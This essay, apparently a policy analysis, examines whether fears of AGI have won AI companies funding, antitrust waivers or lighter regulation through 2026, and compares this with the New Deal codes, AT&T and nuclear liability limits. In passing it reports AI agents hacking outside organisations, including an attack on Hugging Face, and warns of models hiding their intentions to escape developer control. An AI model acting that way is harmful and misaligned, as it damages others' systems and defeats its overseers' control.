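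Fear of AI probably mattered most to Anthropic's fundraising when the company was new. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to work on AI risk, led a $580 million round the next year. Anthropic had no commercial product at the time, so customer demand can't explain these investments. The two rounds total $704 million, or 0.5% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026.

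Commercial demand explains the rest much better. Stan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026. By June, more than 1,000 customers were paying over $1 million a year, according to PitchBook. Investors who expected that growth to continue had a reason to buy shares even if they dismissed the risk of extinction.

The prospectus is also evidence that the threat was not what sold the shares. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentioned the danger only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. It would have had every reason to emphasize the danger if that was what attracted investors.

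Capital goes to so few companies because computing costs so much. When competing at the frontier means spending hundreds of billions of dollars, only a handful of firms can do it, whatever they say about the danger of AGI.

The warning may still have contributed indirectly. Amodei says many of Anthropic's employees joined because of some responsible practice. If their work produced better models, and those models attracted customers, the company's reputation for safety helped it earn money from people who had never thought about AGI. Fear of AGI probably also helped to create Anthropic, although ordinary demand later made it rich. Without the small early investments, there might have been no company for later investors to fund.

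### One national project

Some people apply the safe hands argument to a country and conclude that it should run a single project. Like Aschenbrenner, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was thinking of a rival with AGI when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. It asked Congress to authorize multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies.

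The commission did not ask those companies to merge, so its plan could have given public money to the firms already ahead without ending the race between them. It also did not require public control of the result in return for the funding, though that would be the obvious condition to set.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined a true merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which the research organization Forethought published in December 2024. They found one clear benefit, that Western developers would stop racing each other. A project without domestic competitors could spend longer on safety tests without losing customers.

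The effect on the race with China is less certain. Pooling chips and researchers might lengthen the West's lead, or it might provoke the kind of Chinese response that Deogin feared. The effect on security is also uncertain. A government could protect one project better than several, but that project would be a more valuable target, and spies would need to break into only one place.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power. While several companies have similar models, customers can switch, and each company has a reason to sell its best systems widely. Staff can move to a competitor, and rivals can expose one another's false claims. A single project could keep its strongest AI for itself, and whoever controlled it might face no one with comparable abilities. They tentatively conclude that merging the projects would do more harm than good, but think further research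 could change their view.

Their objection also applies to private companies that want to lead. A company that got far enough ahead would have most of the power of a single national project without any legislature having voted for it.

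## Has the threat won AI companies exemptions from oversight?

Unlike secrecy or fundraising, an exemption from a law needs a public body's consent. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into other organizations' computers, the heads of several leading AI companies backed a proposal to slow down together. Competition law might forbid that, so the proposal came with a request for an antitrust waiver. This request fits the theory of securitization more closely than any earlier one by AI companies, because they cited the danger of their own technology when asking for a law to be suspended.

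### What Amodei asked for

When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, AI had started to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). This might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to come as AI improved. He was warning about loss of control, but the disaster he feared within a year was economic damage rather than extinction.

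Amodei's plan had three steps. The first was access for outside evaluators, which he wanted governments to require of Anthropic's competitors too. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei called parts of the second step "legally challenging". According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations in this step would need a narrow waiver.

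Under this plan, companies would keep training models but spend longer making each one safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He also said the companies would not lose their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown.

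The request leaves the scope of the waiver open. A waiver that lets companies discuss how to test a model for deception could be narrow, because they would be sharing knowledge. But Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. Those need a much broader waiver, because companies that agree how fast next year's models may improve are deciding how hard to compete.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with him within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

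Congress may already have had a more modest version to consider. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff in July that would exempt AI companies when they share information about threats. This exemption is easier to defend, because warning a rival about a new hacking technique does not limit what either company sells.

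### Why a joint slowdown worries competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did when it paused releases in November. But an agreement between competitors to produce less, or to improve their products more slowly, is suspect because they no longer have to fear losing customers to one another.

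Suppose four AI companies each sell a chatbot for $20 a month, and each could save $10 billion a year by improving it more slowly. A company that slowed down alone would save the $10 billion but might lose $15 billion in sales to the other three. If all four slowed down, each would save the $10 billion and keep most of its customers, who would pay the same price for a chatbot that improved more slowly.

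These numbers are consistent with either a safety agreement or a cartel. Amodei says companies need to coordinate because slowing down alone would hurt any one of them, and members of a cartel coordinate for the same reason. If the danger is real, the public gets something in return for slower progress, but the companies save money either way.

American courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing whether they help competition more than they harm it. A contributor to Lawfare proposes that officials announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

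Another Lawfare article explains that a coordinated pause is the hardest case. It quotes an earlier statement in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". A cement company that publicly offered to cut production if its rivals did the same would soon draw scrutiny from antitrust authorities.

Even the rule of reason might not protect an agreement among AI companies to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous and said that anyone who believed this should take it to Congress. The AI companies' best argument for a joint slowdown is also that competition between them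 is dangerous, so they have reason to want an exemption from antitrust law instead of relying on the courts.

### How officials and customers responded

The first public sign of the Trump administration's view came on September 15. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from newcomers, and that the exemption made the request look worse. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson did not name Anthropic and was giving his personal opinion.

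Ferguson had a point about companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust waiver. Regulation can keep new competitors out, and a waiver can let existing ones stop competing, so together they could leave customers with little protection. But someone who sincerely feared AI would probably ask for both, since a pact among four companies achieves little if a fifth is free to race ahead. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes Ferguson as doubting the companies' sincerity, but it matters more whether the waiver would expire, whether a public body would set the pace of development, and whether newcomers could join on equal terms.

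Three days later, four consumers brought a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in federal court in Northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and treble damages, or three times what the slowdown cost customers. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the people allegedly harmed as paid subscribers.

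The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer, Altman's response as the acceptance and Lehane's remark as the confirmation. They also cite the waiver request, arguing that the companies knew they were coordinating because Amodei said some conversations would need a waiver, and that they meant to go ahead anyway because Altman refused to wait for one.

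Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are fake. They have little need to, because under the 1978 decision a sincere fear of competition is no defense. American law protects joint lobbying of the government, so the companies can legally ask for a waiver together. The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed to slow down before anyone gave them permission, and that models then improved more slowly than they otherwise would have. Applauding a rival's essay doesn't prove either. Lehane's remark would help the plaintiffs more if the joint work turned out to concern the pace of development rather than, for example, ways of testing models.

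The lawsuit also shows that Congress would have to change the law to protect the companies from being sued by customers. Even if Ferguson had welcomed their plan and promised not to enforce the law against them, customers could still have sued.

According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building protection against competitors. The reported request is hard to reconcile with Amodei's public request for a "narrow" exemption. The companies may have asked for more in private, or Law360 may have described the same request differently, since an antitrust lawyer could see any permission to set a common pace as broad.

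Critics of big technology companies also criticized the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse" and propose their own way of structuring safety talks. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. It had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead. But that doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, supported the idea, unless they also believed in the danger or expected to save money.

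### What antitrust experts thought

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, asked antitrust specialists with a range of political views whether a safety slowdown needed special protection. Its report, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), found that most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber chose the specialists and summarized their answers, so the report is only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

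Their reasons varied. One thought major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentives to keep AI safe, and so wanted regulation in advance instead of permission to cooperate. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. A third cited the 1978 decision and feared that agencies able to excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety would soon face requests to excuse it for other social goals. At least one was open to an exemption, out of concern that explicit coordination without it might gradually erode competition.

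By early December 2026, nobody had granted the waiver. The companies had made a securitizing move, but the people able to act on it had not accepted it. Those people may still have taken the danger seriously. Most of the Chamber's experts thought existing law could accommodate genuine safety work, perhaps with letters from officials saying whether they would challenge a particular plan.

### The White House accord

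On September 29, eleven days after the lawsuit, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

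1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

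The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Banks have similar controls, internal checks and auditors, but they also have a government supervisor who can punish them. Under the accord, reports of a problem go no further than the company's own directors. A director who reads an alarming audit may have to choose between delaying a product and saying nothing, and shareholders will usually prefer that the product be released on time.

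On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models started hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Because the warnings already existed, more monitoring alone would not have solved the problem. An outside auditor with direct access to the board might have made the warnings harder to ignore, and a regulator with the power to stop the tests would have made them harder still to ignore.

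The accord's outside audits and independent board committee would add real oversight at a company like xAI, which got a failing grade for safety that summer, if the company carried them out. There was no comprehensive federal AI safety law for the accord to replace, but it may have reduced the pressure to pass one. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though the matter were settled, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asks Congress to act.

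The accord also gave the companies part of what Amodei had wanted. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, now with the president's approval. That approval gives them no legal exemption, and an agreement about the pace of progress would carry the same legal risk as before. But officials might find it awkward to object to meetings the White House had arranged.

The accord looks more like a decision not to regulate than an exemption from existing rules. The companies got it without having to claim that humanity was in danger. Trump, who had dismissed that danger two weeks earlier, valued the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself.

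### California's two safety bills

The companies' earlier record helps us judge what they want from regulation. In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to test them for dangerous abilities and keep a way to shut them down, and the state could have sued over serious harm. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticize the bill as alarmist because the Center for AI Safety helped draft it and it concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

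Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, although Altman and Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. The companies' opposition is evidence against the idea that they used fear of extinction to get rules that suited them. OpenAI argued that safety rules for the most capable models belonged in federal law, and that a state law would drive away engineers and endanger America's lead. LeCun, then at Meta, said that the case for such regulation rested on an illusion of existential risk. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic, after asking for changes and getting some of them, told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

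AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* presents this as a reversal, since large parts of the industry had called for regulation and then fought a bill that required little more than documentation and review from the largest companies. OpenAI could reply that it had only ever wanted federal rules, but that reply is weaker because Congress was not close to passing any. The episode fits badly with a simple account in which companies use fear to capture regulators, because most of the large companies tried to avoid the rule that the fear had inspired.

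Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require the state's approval before a release. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI had asked California to accept a company's federal or European safety commitments instead of requiring it to follow separate state rules. That would have reduced duplication but also given the state less control.

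### Exemptions in the name of China

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan, two of which would have relieved the company of legal burdens. One was federal protection from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the government. The other was for the government to defend the view that training on copyrighted work is "fair use", the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have free access to data and American ones do not.

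The threat here was a rival's victory, so the argument would work even if AI posed no danger of its own. It is also incomplete, because American companies could pay for access to the same books, and the argument leaves out how much paying would slow them down. Chinese companies' disregard for copyright would not by itself justify leaving American authors unpaid.

OpenAI did not get a special exemption from copyright law, and it was still up to the courts to decide whether AI training was legal. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), in The Rio Times, reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one said such copying would often be illegal. The judges considered how the companies had used the books and whether that use hurt the market for the books. In November 2026, authors and news publishers were still suing OpenAI.

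In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal state laws, but the prospect of a federal lawsuit may discourage states from passing more.

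Amodei had publicly opposed the ten-year freeze, which he considered too blunt. That makes Anthropic's next step harder to explain.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would override some state AI laws. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

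Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

California's SB 53 also uses the figures of $1 billion and 50 people, but to define which risks a company must plan for. Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government can act, and would also require the risk to be imminent. Suppose evaluators find that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but they know of nobody who plans to try. The risk is serious, but a company's lawyers could argue that it isn't imminent. A model that hides its intentions until it can escape, the kind of danger Anthropic warns about most, would be even harder to stop in time.

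Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

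Anthropic said the draft was a framework it had promoted openly since June, put into legal language. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had wanted to see such language, that the draft left out some things Anthropic hoped would become law, and that the ideas on pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a draft bill shows legislators what a company is asking for, so a weak one sets a low starting point for negotiation.

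The strongest reaction came from people who share Anthropic's fears. In the economist's terms, they were the Baptists, and they objected to the bootlegger's version of the law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a description of AI safety advocates as "viscerally angry" and reports that the company promised changes. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company with a reputation for promoting safety that was suddenly on the defensive.

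### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture" since at least October 2025, when he said its strategy was based on "fear-mongering". In August 2026 he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, answers that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. When Amodei proposed legislation in November that included outside testing and government power to block risky training, Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture" too, according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that the proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

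The charge fits some of Anthropic's proposals better than others. A waiver that let the leading companies set a common pace could easily serve them at their customers' expense. The October draft would have protected developers from the government in several ways. But the November proposal would let officials stop Anthropic's own training, so it would protect the company only if Anthropic controlled those officials or was the only company able to meet their conditions. Sacks has not shown that either is true. SB 53 also fits his charge poorly, because it applies its heaviest duties to large developers and spares small ones.

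His own alternative also leaves the industry with a great deal of power. The accord he praised has no regulator, so companies don't need to capture one. They run the controls themselves, and their directors decide what to do about failures.

Companies have therefore had little success citing AGI's danger to get out of laws. They cited it in seeking the antitrust waiver, and Anthropic cited several of the same risks in its draft bill, but neither the waiver nor the bill had become law by early December. Appeals to China were somewhat more effective, helping to bring about Trump's order against state laws. The companies' greatest freedom comes from the lack of a comprehensive federal safety law, which officials who doubted or dismissed the danger did much to preserve.

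### Scrutiny that safety fears helped to bring

The fears also prompted investigations of the companies. On September 28, the day before the accord, Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, reported that Ferguson had warned he would hold people responsible for a "rogue" AI's actions and would not let them blame the tool. In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

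The FTC needed no emergency powers for this investigation, because it has long had authority over unfair and deceptive business practices. That authority could cover a company that promises safeguards it does not have. The accord may even help such a case, because investigators can compare a company's conduct with its public commitment to four layers of control. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

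Safety may not be the FTC's only motive. Anthropic has openly clashed with the administration, and Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so an inquiry that burdens the company could also please the president's supporters. But the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI as well, and both companies had disclosed break-ins by their own models. The question of who benefits applies to regulators as much as to companies, but a politically useful investigation may still uncover real failures.

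California went further and sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". A company that describes its technology as dangerous will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and its warnings can become evidence against it. Companies hoping to profit from fear therefore have a reason to be cautious.

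The table lists the main requests for exemptions or lighter oversight, including some that did not come from AI companies alone.

| What someone asked for | Threat or reason they gave | Who decided | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veto of SB 1047 (2024) | Lost innovation and weaker American leadership; some opponents denied the danger | Governor Newsom | Veto |
| Accepting federal or European commitments in place of state rules (OpenAI, 2025) | Duplicate regulation | California's legislature and governor | SB 53 became law |
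| Government support for treating AI training as fair use (OpenAI, 2025) | Losing to China | Courts | Mixed rulings, with cases against OpenAI pending |
| A ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) | Conflicting rules and competition with China | Congress | The Senate removed it, 99–1; Trump later ordered legal challenges to state laws |
| An antitrust waiver for a joint slowdown (September 2026) | AI that improves itself or escapes control | Congress; regulators could only decline to enforce the law | No waiver |
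| Self-policing under the White House accord (September 2026) | Recent safety failures, with the president dismissing extinction | The president and six companies | Voluntary controls and no new legal duties |
| Limits on blocking models and an override of some state laws (Anthropic's draft, October 2026) | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Congress | Not law; Anthropic promised to revise it |

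## What happened when earlier threats brought private firms special treatment?

AI companies have won few legal exemptions by citing the danger of AGI, but other American firms have gained large ones in the name of other dangers. Four well-documented cases arose from the Great Depression, the Cold War, the risk of a nuclear accident and the attacks of September 11, 2001. None of these threatened all of humanity, but each led officials to treat private companies in ways that ordinary law would not have allowed.

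### Industry codes in the Depression

When Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, about a quarter of American workers had no job. Many business leaders blamed ruinous competition. Companies kept cutting prices and then wages, and workers who earned less bought less. In 1931 Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, had proposed that trade associations coordinate production and prices under government supervision.

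Congress adopted much of this idea in June 1933. The *National Industrial Recovery Act*, as reproduced by DocsTeach, declared a "national emergency productive of widespread unemployment" and let each industry write a "code of fair competition". Once the president approved a code, it bound the whole industry, and companies that followed it were exempt from antitrust law. They could agree on how hard to compete, as the AI companies asked to do in 2026.

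The exemption came with conditions. A trade association had to file information about its activities with the president before its members could benefit, according to the text in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *New Deal Legislation*. The International Labour Office noted that codes had to cover collective bargaining, maximum hours and minimum wages, and that the president could impose a code on an industry that did not submit one. It also stressed that the act would last only two years.

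In practice, the industries had the advantage. The National Recovery Administration, which supervised the codes, approved more than 500 of them in under two years and relied on companies for facts about costs and capacity. Many codes banned sales below cost or made companies announce price cuts in advance, which exposed any company that undercut the others. After small firms complained, Roosevelt created a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow. The official *Codes of Fair Competition* dates the order to March 7, 1934. The board reported that large companies were using the codes to tighten their control of industries, and Roosevelt abolished the board within months of creating it.

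The government prosecuted the Schechter brothers, who sold poultry in Brooklyn, for violations of their industry's code that included selling an unfit chicken and ignoring the rules on wages and hours. It defended the code partly by pointing to the national crisis. In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the government, writing in the opinion reproduced in Teaching American History's *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, "Extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power." The official summary in the U.S. Supreme Court's *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935) adds that Congress may not transfer its essential lawmaking functions to others. The justices did not have to decide whether the emergency was real or whether the codes helped.

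The act had three weeks left. But Roosevelt had already asked Congress to extend it for two years, so the codes might well have lasted past the original deadline if the Schechters had lost.

Economists still disagree about how much damage the codes did. The American recovery from the Depression was very weak, and real wages in several sectors rose well above trend, whereas standard theory predicts a strong recovery with low real wages. In *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, Cole and Ohanian (2004) argue that this happened because the government let companies collude if they paid high wages. In their account, workers who kept their jobs in these industries shared the gains, while customers paid more and companies hired fewer people. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that linking collusion to high wages did more harm than collusion itself. If they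 are right, the obligation Congress imposed in return for the exemption made the exemption more harmful.

The Levy Institute, an economics research center, examined this thesis critically in a brief written during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Part of the disagreement is about the New Deal as a whole. A defender can credit its public works with helping the recovery and still accept that the 1933 act was badly designed and badly run. The economist Gauti Eggertsson goes further and defends the codes themselves, arguing that when interest rates are close to zero and prices are falling, people who expect prices to rise will spend sooner. All these estimates depend on models, because nobody can rerun the economy without the codes. The evidence that large firms used the codes against small ones is more direct.

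### AT&T and the Defense Department

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, for monopolizing telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, the subsidiary that made the equipment. Four months later, while the suit was still pending, Truman (1949) asked AT&T to take over running the Sandia laboratory, part of the atomic weapons program, as "an exceptional service in the national interest."

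AT&T used this dependence to fight the lawsuit. Judge Harold Greene recounted the episode in 1982 in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, a later case against the company, drawing on a congressional investigation. In 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, met the defense secretary to ask for help in suspending the earlier case. The secretary then requested an indefinite postponement. Nobody in the Defense Department had independently checked whether a trial would interfere with military work, and the attorney general refused the request.

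The following year, the Defense Department asked AT&T to explain why the department should want the case to end. AT&T wrote its answer to look like the department's own work. A week later the new defense secretary, Charles Wilson, signed a letter almost identical to AT&T's draft and had it hand-carried to the attorney general, Herbert Brownell. In it, he warned that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

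The Justice Department and AT&T settled in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its patents and stay out of any business except communications services for the public. A judge approved the terms at a hearing whose transcript is six pages long. No witness had testified in the case, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981). When a House subcommittee investigated, the Justice Department withheld its files, so the subcommittee had to piece together the negotiations from other agencies' records and AT&T's own.

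The Defense Department's letter may not have decided the outcome. About two weeks before Wilson sent it, Brownell had told AT&T's lawyer that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to the lawyer's memorandum. *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, from History of Computer Communications, describes an administration friendlier to business that wanted to clear 144 antitrust cases, and a government afraid of what might happen if it broke up the world's largest corporation. National security may have given Brownell a respectable reason to do what he already wanted.

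The patent licenses were the public's main gain. AT&T had to license its existing patents free and later ones for a reasonable royalty. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares inventions that built on Bell patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other owners. It finds a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In the study's 2017 version, follow-on innovation rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies.

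AT&T's continued control of the network probably explains the difference. A new firm could use a Bell patent to make a better hearing aid and sell it to anyone, but the main potential customer for a better telephone switch was AT&T, which bought from Western Electric. The licenses benefited many other industries but didn't fix the problem the government had sued over.

### The same argument in 1981

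The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and the trial began in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president. His defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, soon urged the Justice Department to drop the case because the military needed AT&T's network to control its strategic weapons. William Baxter, the new head of the antitrust division, told reporters that he intended to "litigate it to the eyeballs", according to *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983). In June the Defense Department finished a study predicting that a breakup would have "a lethal long-term effect" on the nation's ability to rely on its telephone network.

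AT&T offered the study as evidence, and Greene held a hearing on how the department had produced it. His August ruling, *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (Greene, 1981), found that officials had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical portions. Nobody at the agency that prepared the study seemed to have the skills to verify them. AT&T was also the only private company allowed to review the draft.

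Greene admitted the study anyway, because the department had held the same opinion since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. But he gave it less weight than an independent study. He did not blame AT&T for answering a government request, but he criticized the defense officials for directly helping a company that their own government was suing.

A task force from several cabinet departments recommended that Reagan order an end to the case, but the decision was left to Baxter, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies. It settled partly because Greene had already found that the government's evidence supported its main claims, and partly because AT&T wanted to escape the ban on selling computers that it had accepted in 1956 to end the first case.

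Federal law now required Judge Greene to decide whether such a settlement served the public interest. He received more than 600 comments, changed several terms and kept the power to enforce the agreement himself. Greene explained, in a passage quoted by Bolling, that AT&T and government departments had cooperated since the 1950s "in a manner that does not instill confidence".

The Defense Department had wanted to preserve the monopoly but got a narrower safeguard, which required the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Bolling, an Army colonel who managed military communications, thought the breakup had damaged a valuable national network, but he still expected competition to bring the military some new opportunities.

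It is hard to say how much AT&T's special treatment harmed the public. In 1949 the government asked for AT&T to be separated from Western Electric, but AT&T kept it even after the breakup took effect in 1984. Competitors kept complaining for decades that AT&T shut them out. But the Federal Judicial Center reports that after the breakup, consumers paid more for telephone service and were less satisfied with its quality.

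### A limit on nuclear liability

The nuclear industry of the 1950s resembles today's AI developers in that the danger came from its own product. A 1957 government study estimated that a very severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would not cover anything close to that amount, and companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. But the government wanted civilian nuclear power, partly to show that the United States led the world in peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

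Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, or 8% of the estimated property damage. Private insurance would cover the first $60 million and the government the rest. Congress limited the arrangement to ten years, hoping insurers would learn enough by then to offer more coverage.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current system. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that amount, the owners of all 95 large commercial reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. For example, if an accident caused $10 billion in damages, insurance would pay $500 million and the owners would owe $100 million per reactor. The law limits their payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so they would need just over four years to pay.

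With a 5% surcharge, victims could get at most about $16.3 billion from the industry per accident. Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage beyond that. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, so Congress would have to decide whether to cover at least $42 billion.

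In return for the liability limit, reactor owners pay for insurance and must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to spend years proving negligence. The American Nuclear Society points out that a single federal court can hear all the claims, which speeds up payment. When the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, coverage was already available by the time the governor recommended an evacuation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Payments eventually totaled about $71 million, well within the plant's own insurance. No American accident has yet required more than this first layer of coverage.

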